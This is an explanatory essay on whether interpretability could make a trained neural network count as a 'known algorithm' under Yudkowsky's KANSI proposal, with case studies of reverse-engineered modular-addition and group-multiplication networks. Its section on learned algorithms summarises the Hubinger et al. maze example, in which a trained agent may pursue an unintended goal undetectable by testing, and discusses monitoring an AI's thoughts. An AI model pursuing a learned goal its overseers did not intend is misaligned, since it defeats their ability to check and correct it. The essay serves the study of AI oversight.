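# Could interpretability make a trained neural network count as a known algorithm?

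## What did the known-algorithm condition demand, and why?

The known-algorithm condition is a proposed safety requirement that the first very powerful artificial intelligence should run on algorithms people understand, so that they can follow its reasoning while it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in the mid-2010s. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The condition is one half of a design he named "known-algorithm non-self-improving", or KANSI.

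An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Programmers write the algorithms in ordinary software, so somebody understood each step when it was written. The developers of today's leading AI systems wrote a training procedure, which produced a neural network whose own procedure nobody wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If the field succeeded, people might come to know a network's algorithm after training, and the network might then satisfy Yudkowsky's condition.

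### Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that loosely resembles the working of a nerve cell. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function *f* to the total:

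activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of *f* is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, until the last layer produces an output such as an image label or a prediction of the next word. When a finished network runs, its activations change with every input but its weights stay fixed. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, has billions of weights or more.

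Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers (the architecture), but they do not choose the weights. These start at random values, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

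new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program does this for all the weights at once and repeats it over a huge number of examples. The core of the program fits in a few hundred lines of code.

Nothing in those lines describes how to translate French or add two numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting capabilities. Anthropic, which develops Claude, similarly wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us".

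A developer can look up every weight and recompute every activation, but lacks a description in larger units that a person could reason with. Interpretability researchers look for such units, including features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents internally. An image model might represent a curve or a dog's ear, and a language model might represent the fact that the text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as combining features for wheels and windows into a feature for cars.

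A single neuron often responds to several kinds of feature, so researchers first have to work out which parts to divide a network into. Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of reverse engineering as three steps, which apply equally to an engine or a piece of software: breaking the object into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers mostly used older interpretability methods to explain why a model made one particular decision, for example by marking the pixels that mattered most. In mechanistic work, they try to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. A 2025 review, *Unboxing the Black Box*, likewise contrasts the causal, component-level aims of mechanistic work with the surface correlations that other methods provide.

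### The KANSI design

Yudkowsky proposed the known-algorithm non-self-improving (KANSI) agent on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment. He last edited the list of AI types that includes it on 30 December 2015, according to the copy in LessWrong's *Strategic AGI typology*. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* defines a KANSI scenario as one in which the first "pivotal" powerful AI, roughly the first one able to change the world's strategic situation, consists of known, human-understood algorithms and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage over other systems might come simply from a very large computing cluster. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that could crack protein folding and build nanotechnology by running "correctly structured algorithms akin to deep learning" on Google's or Amazon's machines. Its builders would be cautious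 enough to have people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve.

Two Arbital pages give shorter wordings of the condition. *Strategic AGI typology* describes AIs "where we know and understand all the component algorithms". *Task-directed AGI* describes known-algorithm AIs as modifying themselves very weakly or not at all, so that "their algorithms and representations are mostly known and mostly stable". The second wording is less strict because of the word "mostly", but it also covers representations, the forms in which a system holds what it has learned about the world. This adds to the demand because people can understand every component of a program without being able to read its representations.

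The condition was proposed for task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), a modest goal by the standards of alignment writing at the time. A task-directed AGI carries out human orders of limited scope, whereas an autonomous system pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Building the task-directed kind might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", in Arbital's words. Known algorithms were meant to reduce it further, and Yudkowsky named three problems that they would make much simpler.

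One is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when able to build a successor or modify its own code, it would create only agents that think similarly in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips, which would build only other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough, lacks this stability because it may approve of building a maximiser whose results it expects to be good enough. A safety property can therefore disappear the first time an agent rewrites itself. Designers of a system that never rewrites itself need much less assurance of reflective stability.

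Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal to things in the world when the designers do not know how the system will represent the world. The standard illustration, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI's model of the world marks every carbon atom with the number 6 and lists its bonds, the programmers can write a goal that counts the 6s bonded to four other 6s. But if the AI later discovers nuclear physics and adopts a model of protons and electrons, that goal no longer has anything to count. The problem is harder still if the world-model is an arbitrary program that merely predicts the AI's sensory data well. Such a program may represent the environment in detail, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its inner workings.

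Arbital suggests that known algorithms might prevent this problem in practice. The AI might then have a known representation that would not change suddenly, and the programmers could read through the updates fast enough to keep the goal attached to the right objects.

The third benefit of knowing the algorithm is that it helps engineers limit dangerous capabilities. A general intelligence has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers cannot simply make it better at one than the other. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, they need to understand the system's subprocesses well before they can tell which capabilities will separate cleanly from the rest.

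Reflective stability becomes easier mainly because the AI does not modify itself. Keeping the AI's goal attached to its object and limiting its abilities both depend on people knowing what goes on inside the system, and interpretability might supply that knowledge.

The non-self-improving half of the condition required the builders to give up any capability the AI could gain by improving itself. Their intention alone would not prevent self-improvement, because an AI might change how it thinks by building outside tools, much as people, who cannot modify their own brains, invented calculators.

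Yudkowsky left open whether a KANSI design could be the first to reach a pivotal level. That depends on how much capability self-modification yields and at what stage, and he regarded both as unknown. If the gains are large and come early, a careful project could fall behind a less careful one, and reasonable effort and coordination might not prevent it. He gave this as one reason MIRI did not confine its research to KANSI designs.

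### Learning algorithm and learned algorithm

In a trained system, "known algorithm" can refer to either the learning algorithm or the learned algorithm. The learning algorithm is the written procedure that produces the network, such as gradient descent on a given architecture. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the network carries out with its final weights. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called the learning procedure the "base optimizer", since it searches for weights that score well, and used "learned algorithm" for the resulting model.

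One of their hypothetical examples shows that engineers can know a learning algorithm completely without knowing what the trained agent has learned. Engineers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would earn the same reward throughout training, and would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The engineers know the learning algorithm and the reward, and can inspect every training maze, but they can't tell from this which of the two agents they have.

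Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about learned algorithms that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search through possible plans or actions for those that score high on some internal objective. They warned that safety properties of the learning algorithm may not carry over to such a learned algorithm. They also argued that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. If so, knowing the training procedure and doing ordinary testing would not settle whether a network is an optimiser, which matters for safety.

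Yudkowsky's definition does not separate the two senses, but his remarks in the discussion below it show which one he needed. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who doubted that self-modification was a distinct danger. Yudkowsky wrote that one could define a neural network undergoing gradient descent as "improving itself", but that in the systems of the time this did not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understood what was going on. Training by gradient descent therefore did not disqualify a system. He pictured an organisation that built a large AI out of parts "vaguely analogous to deep belief networks", a type of layered network from the 2000s, and ran current algorithms or minor variations of them on vast computing power. The AI's representation would be "reasonably transparent and known so that we can monitor the AI's thoughts". This would not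 require a huge effort to make transparency survive self-improvement, or the AI's help in that effort.

Monitoring an AI's thoughts requires knowing the learned algorithm, or at least the representations it uses. But Yudkowsky's stated reason for expecting such knowledge was that the builders would be "just taking known algorithms" and running them at scale, which concerns the learning algorithm. As the maze example shows, knowing the learning algorithm does not in general mean knowing what it has learned. Yudkowsky was describing the circumstances in which KANSI would become relevant, not predicting them, so his comment should not be treated as a failed forecast about neural networks. It does still treat transparency as a consequence of using known algorithms.

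Another Arbital article, *Advanced agent properties*, gives a reason to doubt this. According to the article, strong enough end-to-end optimisation of components that can represent large computer programs may produce agent-like processes inside a system. The optimiser might be an AI or "human-crafted clever algorithms running on 10,000 GPUs", the processors used to train neural networks. The second case fairly describes how companies now produce language models.

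### What deep learning kept and what it lost

In deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, the learning algorithm is still known. Gradient descent is textbook mathematics, and the engineers who train a model know its architecture exactly. The algorithm that the network learns is obscure, both because it is undocumented and because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that rely on the texture of an elephant's hide more than on its shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. For some tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, people have no method of their own to compare with the network's. This task is close to Yudkowsky's own example of what a KANSI system might do. Specialised networks learned to do it without their developers first having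 to understand how it could be done.

Trained networks come closer to meeting the demand that representations be "mostly stable", because their weights stay fixed until developers train them again. If somebody had an account of a network's learned algorithm, it would remain valid while that version was in use, though each further round of training could make parts of it obsolete.

The last, unanswered comment below Yudkowsky's article raises the difficulty directly. A reader asked where in his classification to put an agent that is good at finding new features and training itself on them. Its builders would give it an initial set of features, and over time it would replace them with much better ones that fit the data. The reader thought something like this might even reach the level of AGI, and pointed out that it was not "self-modification" in the classic sense.

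If "known" covers only the learning algorithm, the reader's agent qualifies, because its builders wrote the procedure by which it finds features. If the builders must also be able to monitor its thoughts, it qualifies only as long as somebody can work out what each new feature stands for. Modern networks are a more extreme case, because their builders start them with no features beyond a basic encoding of text or pixels. People can therefore learn about a network's features only by examining it after training has begun to form them.

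## What would it take to know the algorithm inside a trained network?

A network's weights and architecture exactly specify its learned algorithm. They determine the output for every input, and a large enough computer can calculate it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) therefore describes neural networks as fully transparent mathematically, although people can seldom interpret the mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Even with that access, researchers usually can't say how a network performs its task.

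Compiled software presents a similar problem. Programmers write source code, in which variables have names and the steps follow some visible plan. A compiler translates this into a binary, the low-level instructions that the processor carries out. The binary determines everything the program does, but it lacks the names and most of the visible plan. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a binary, its architecture to the processor and its activations to the program's memory. Someone who reverse engineers a binary has to work out which pieces of memory form a variable and what it stands for, because a line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Interpretability researchers have to do the same with a network's activations.

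In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out one important difference between a software binary and a trained network. The binary once had source code, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Researchers are therefore trying to write source code for a network that never had any. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, the aim is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the informal outline of a program that programmers write for each other.

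### Creel's kinds of transparency and Marr's levels

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of how a program works. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, including how its parts work together. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including its hardware and input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading the telescope's code. Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three kinds of knowledge without the other two.

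Run transparency is the easiest kind to obtain for a trained network, because developers can repeat a run and record every activation. Creel also counts what people learn about the influence of the training data as run transparency. For example, when Google researchers generated images that a classifier would score highly as dumbbells, the images showed arms as well as weights, probably because the training photographs had shown people lifting dumbbells.

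Neural networks mostly lack functional transparency. Creel notes that an observer could trace how thousands of neurons respond to a new image, and so predict how the network would classify it, without learning why the classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. The networks then lack structural transparency too, since nobody can explain how the weights realise an algorithm that nobody has identified. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) draws this conclusion about the learned algorithm but counts the learning algorithm as transparent in both respects.

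The vision scientist David Marr had proposed a different division in his book *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds prices because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't affect the bill and that returning an item will cancel its price, and these expectations define addition. The middle level is a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child may add with a pencil using the same algorithm that the register carries out with transistors.

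The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a correct account of one may not determine the account of another. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer can calculate it step by step, and a laser with photographic plates can produce the same result by a quite different, parallel method.

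Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Marr's levels to neural networks. The bottom level is the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, about which people already know essentially everything. The middle level is the learned algorithm and the features it operates on. Arbital's wording of the known-algorithm condition required both "algorithms and representations" to be mostly known, which means knowing Marr's middle level. Both are needed because a description of a procedure is of little use without a description of its notation. Marr's example is multiplication, which is manageable in Arabic numerals and very awkward in Roman ones.

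Marr thought the top level was the most important. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without first understanding aerodynamics. This is a difficulty for interpretability because the top level of a language model is partly unknown. Its developers chose the objective of predicting the next word, but they cannot tell from that objective which smaller problems the network solves to make a prediction.

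### Soares's tests

Nate Soares of MIRI extended the comparison with binaries in remarks that another writer paraphrased on LessWrong. Someone looking at machine code for the first time might learn how the processor handles instructions and recognise recurring patterns in memory use. What they learned would be true and useful, but they would still be far from understanding the full source code from which the binary came. Soares accepted that interpretability was making real progress, but thought that people who saw the advances up close could forget how much was missing.

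He suggested some signs of the deeper kind of understanding. People who had it could predict how a system would work outside the range in which they had observed it. They could name a new model's specific capabilities, or specific ways to exploit it, before anyone discovered them by trial. After learning how a network does something that programmers cannot yet code, they could build a better version by hand. He said nobody had done these things. His example of what success might look like was a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the network's method had been new to mathematics, people would have learned a new algorithm from it.

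Requiring a team to build the capability by hand is stricter than the known-algorithm condition needs. A language model stores an enormous number of facts as well as procedures, and a team could understand how the model retrieves and uses those facts without being able to type them all in. Requiring the team to rewrite one part is more reasonable. Olah's team did this for a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image network, writing the whole circuit from scratch based on their understanding of it.

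Readers also disagreed about how much understanding safety requires. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, one reader objected that training a network to generalise well is a different task from rewriting it as "a gleaming wasteless machine". Training it to generalise well might need only a theory of its large-scale properties, while rewriting it needs a detailed view of its cognitive algorithms. Another commenter answered a related complaint, that Soares was asking for elegance, by saying that people could not predict or explain what particular systems do, even inelegantly. If the first commenter is right, developers might get safe behaviour without knowing the algorithm, but that would not satisfy Yudkowsky's condition.

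### Who understands a billion lines of code?

This standard may be unfair, since nobody can keep all of a large conventional program in mind either. W.B. Langdon and Matt Welsh argued about this in 2023 in the letters pages of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Welsh had written that nobody understands how large AI models work. Langdon answered that no person or team fully understands the largest software systems, which can exceed a billion lines of code, yet the world depends on them every day. Welsh agreed that these systems were incredibly complex, but replied that programmers can inspect source code directly, by hand or with analysis tools, whereas a large model is essentially "a bunch of floating point numbers".

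Being able to read the text may not be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds. Programmers who have this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it. Naur described a team that had annotated code and full documentation for another team's compiler and set out to extend it. In several major cases, the new team proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, and the original team saw the problem instantly. Naur concluded that a new team cannot rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone.

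If that is right, the outlook for neural networks is poor, because no original team ever had a theory of the learned algorithm. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that Naur was "dead wrong". Large companies regularly end up with code that none of their remaining staff know, and Goedecke has taken over such code. He starts by following one path through the program from end to end, then branches out, making careful changes as he goes. In his experience, everyone who works on a very large system has a partly incorrect theory of it, but competent engineers still get their work done.

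Goedecke's experience is good evidence that people can rebuild an understanding of a program without help from its authors. It is weaker evidence about networks, because people wrote the code he inherited, and they named things and divided the program up for purposes that another engineer could recognise. They chose each part of it, though they may have chosen poorly. Creel describes climate models full of kludges, local fixes that programmers add for no principled reason except that they make the model run. These fixes can change the algorithm the model carries out. Gradient descent also keeps whatever lowers the loss, so a network could contain many parts that resemble kludges.

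Readable code can also contain unnoticed mistakes. Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors unknown to the field. Ordinary software therefore sets a lower standard than complete mastery. No one has to hold the whole program in mind, and some errors may go unnoticed for years, but an engineer can find out what a given part does in a reasonable time.

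### Five tests for an explanation

Five tests follow from these arguments: coverage, faithfulness, compression, prediction in new conditions, and human understanding. Each test rules out some kind of account that would pass some of the others.

*Coverage* is the share of the network's computation that an explanation accounts for, and researchers have several formal ways of measuring it. Creel shows why it matters. She rejects definitions of transparency that require a person to follow only one path from input to output, because that path might be the one that immediately produces an error message. Engineers can tolerate low coverage in ordinary software because they can read the rest when they need to. Nobody can do the same with an unexplained part of a network unless researchers have a method that would reliably explain it on request.

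An explanation could cover the whole network and still describe the wrong procedure. Creel discusses LIME, a tool that explains one decision of a classifier by fitting a simple formula to its behaviour on similar inputs. For a medical system, LIME might attribute a diagnosis of flu to sneezing and headache without fatigue. The formula matches the system's outputs near that case, but the system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never uses such a formula. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network does inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it layer by layer. If the explanation implies intermediate values s₁, s₂, … and the network's activations are x₁, x₂, …, then sᵢ should closely match xᵢ at every layer i, not only at the output, across the range of inputs in question.

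The weights themselves would pass both tests perfectly, so an explanation also needs *compression*, meaning that it covers many cases with few statements. Olah argues that this is how people understand any program. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so nobody can learn its behaviour case by case. Source code is a short description that covers all the cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and its starting conditions.

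A short description might also only summarise behaviour that researchers have already seen. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both performed the same computation, but experiments on human perception led them to conclude that the brain does not use the first. *Prediction in new conditions* applies the same idea to networks. In the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, somebody who knew the agent's learned algorithm could predict whether it would head for a blue door or some other red object before anyone built a maze containing both.

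The last test is *grasp by people*. A zip file compresses data and lets a computer reproduce it exactly, but it gives a reader no more understanding than the original did. Creel points out that checking a long computation line by line may take more than a human lifetime, even if every line is clear. As in software practice, the test can let a team share the understanding, provided that its members can work out what any part does and how it affects the others.

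Networks can pass these tests to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that people interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough for steering a model's behaviour, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise one. The known-algorithm condition should also require high precision, because the thoughts that people most need to monitor could occur in the part that an explanation leaves out.

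### Known algorithms with unforeseeable outputs

The prediction test could easily be too strict. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The US standards agency has published every step of SHA-256, a widely used hash function whose fingerprints have 256 binary digits. The function cuts the input into blocks and mixes each block through 64 rounds of operations simple enough to do on paper, such as additions and rotations of digits. But changing one letter of the input changes about half the fingerprint's digits on average, and the designers intended there to be no shortcut to the result. To learn the fingerprint of a new file, one has to run the procedure.

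Creel allows for such cases, noting that it may be impossible to predict a system's output without completing its computation. Sometimes even that fails, because no general method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. Marr, however, complained that running many early AI programs was often the only way to find out whether they could handle a case. He blamed this on the lack of a theory of what the programs were supposed to compute. SHA-256 has such a theory and is unpredictable by design. Its users also know some things before they run it, for example how long the output will be and that the same file will always give the same fingerprint.

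Chess programs are closer to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. A traditional one looks several moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a score, using a formula that its programmers wrote. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose that after move A the opponent can reach positions worth +3 or −1 to the program, and after move B positions worth +1 or +2. The program plays B, because the worst outcome of B is +1 and the worst outcome of A is −1. Repeated over millions of positions, this procedure produces moves that its authors could not have found. If they could foresee all its moves, they would play as well as it does. (Many of the strongest programs now score positions with a neural network, so part of their algorithm is learned.)

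The programmers who wrote the traditional program nonetheless know its algorithm, and it passes all five tests. Their source code covers everything the program does and is faithful to it. The code handles more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions in a few thousand lines that another programmer can read. In a new position, they can't name the move, but they know it will be legal and have the best score the search can find. They can predict how the style of play would change if they raised the value of a bishop. After a strange move, they can trace the line of play and the scores that led to it.

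Knowing an algorithm has therefore never meant foreseeing every output. Yudkowsky assumed this in his own proposal, which had builders monitor their AI continuously. They would have had no reason to do so if they could foresee everything it would do.

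## Has any trained network been turned into a known algorithm?

Researchers have come close with some very small networks. The best-documented one does modular addition, the task in Soares's example of what success might look like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 80 gives 17 (130 − 113). The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and it learned to answer nearly all the others, so it must have found a general method.

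The network represents each input number as a list of 128 values, called its embedding. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, brings the two embeddings together. The result passes through a layer of 512 neurons, and a final step scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the number with the highest score.

### Addition on a circle

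The method resembles adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. Each number has a position on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles, so sums that go past the top wrap around. If the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, 50 lies at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same position as 54.2 degrees, where 17 lies.

The network uses several such circles, and the numbers go round some of them many times. A circle's frequency *k* is the number of times they go round it, so the number *a* lies at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network's embedding of *a* contains this point's coordinates, cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), and likewise for *b*.

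Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it cannot simply add the angles. It combines the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry. If A stands for the angle w_k·a and B for the angle w_k·b, the cosine of their sum is

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

and the sine of their sum is

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The final step uses a third identity to compare the result with each candidate answer *c*, and adds up the comparisons from all the circles:

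score(c) = sum over k of α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Here α_k is the weight the network gives to frequency *k*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. All the cosines reach that maximum together when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is when *c* is the right answer.

For 50 + 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113 and every cosine is 1. For c = 18, it is 112 and the cosine at frequency 1 is still about 0.998, so a little noise could make a network that used only frequency 1 confuse 17 with 18. At frequency 40, the cosine for 18 is about −0.61, which separates the two clearly. But a network that used only frequency 40 could confuse 17 with 65, whose cosine is about 0.998 at frequency 40 and −0.89 at frequency 1. A network needs several frequencies because each one rules out mistakes that another would allow. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely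 used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five cosines add up to 5 for 17 and about −1.97 for 18.

### Evidence from inside the network

The researchers found the circles in the network's weights. They also tested the explanation by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

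They found similar results one step earlier, in the layer of neurons. According to the explanation, the final step should need only ten combinations of the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, while removing them and keeping everything else made the network worse than random guessing. The sines and cosines of a + b that the identities require explained over 90% of the variance in the ten combinations. The formula for the scores explained 95% of their variance across all inputs and candidate answers.

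The network improved when the researchers removed everything their formula didn't describe. The 5% of the variance that the formula leaves unexplained seems to be mostly noise that training had not removed. A perfect description would have reproduced these imperfections too, so the formula describes the network's method very well and the individual network slightly less well.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect progress that ordinary testing missed. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network answered the training sums perfectly but failed on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Then its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues showed that the general method had been developing since about pass 1,400 and was in place before the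 sudden rise. They still could not predict when the rise would come.

### A second algorithm, and a gap in the first explanation

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm their networks learned for modular addition. Later work showed that other networks trained on the same task add differently, and that one step of the algorithm still needed an explanation.

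Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the "clock" algorithm and compared two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the clock. The other had fixed attention, which could only average the embeddings of the two numbers. The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, and the midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The second network computed which line the midpoint was closest to, much like finding the right slice of a pizza.

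The score in this "pizza" algorithm has an extra factor:

score(c) = sum over k of |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|·cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. They attributed the difference between the networks to the operations available to each. The clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons can easily compute.

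Both networks answered every sum correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers. As the researchers gradually changed the strength of attention, the networks switched quite sharply from learning one algorithm to learning the other. The pizza algorithm also partly meets one of Soares's tests. Nobody had described it before researchers found it in a network, but programmers have little need for another way to add.

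Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately varied the attention and used a strict definition of a circle. Even so, many of the networks added perfectly by methods the researchers could not describe.

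The unexplained step was in the layer of neurons. It is not obvious how such simple units could carry out the trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues had shown what went into the layer and what came out. Zhong and colleagues had checked the corresponding step in pizza networks by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons of a pizza network do it. Each neuron responds most strongly at a certain angle φ on the circle, and its effect on the scores follows a wave shifted by twice that angle. Added together, the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve:

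∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a+b−c))

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, φ runs over the full circle, and *k* here stands for the whole factor w_k. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, as when you estimate the area under a curve by dividing it into strips.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. But when they used their explanation to guarantee a maximum error without running every sum, the lowest maximum they could prove was between 48% and 70%. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of why the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also trained 151 networks with different random starting weights, and in 100 of them every neuron had the matching input and output frequencies that the explanation requires.

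They also found that the clock formula fitted the main network's overall scores better than the pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%, although this was supposedly a pizza network. The neurons carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helped with exactly the pairs of opposite numbers where the pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final answers.

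The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one. This account could cover more networks than either of the earlier ones, but anyone looking for a particular network's weaknesses would still need to know whether it uses the pizza.

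### Rival explanations of group multiplication

Later work on modular addition mostly refined the earlier explanation. But on a closely related task, two teams studied the same kind of network and reached incompatible conclusions.

The network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as performing both in succession. There are 120 possible reorderings, and combining any two always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example.

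Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Mathematicians know how to choose these matrices so that multiplying two of them corresponds to combining two reorderings. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes candidate *c*. It scores *c* by adding the numbers on the diagonal of the final matrix, and this sum is largest when *c* is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. In the main network, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

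Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of matrices with a single entry. They found that almost every neuron sorts the reorderings into classes called cosets. One such class contains all the reorderings that move a certain object to a certain place. If the neuron fires, the combined reordering is not in that class. With five objects and five places there are 25 such classes, and knowing which of them a reordering belongs to is enough to identify it.

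Stander and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in 128 networks. If it is right, the signals from the two inputs should cancel out when the answer is in a neuron's class, so reversing the sign of one signal should ruin the network's accuracy and reversing both should not affect it. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one signal and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. The loss fell when they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, which they said the matrix account did not predict. They concluded that their rivals' evidence was mostly consistent with cosets too, and that it was "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation even for such a simple task.

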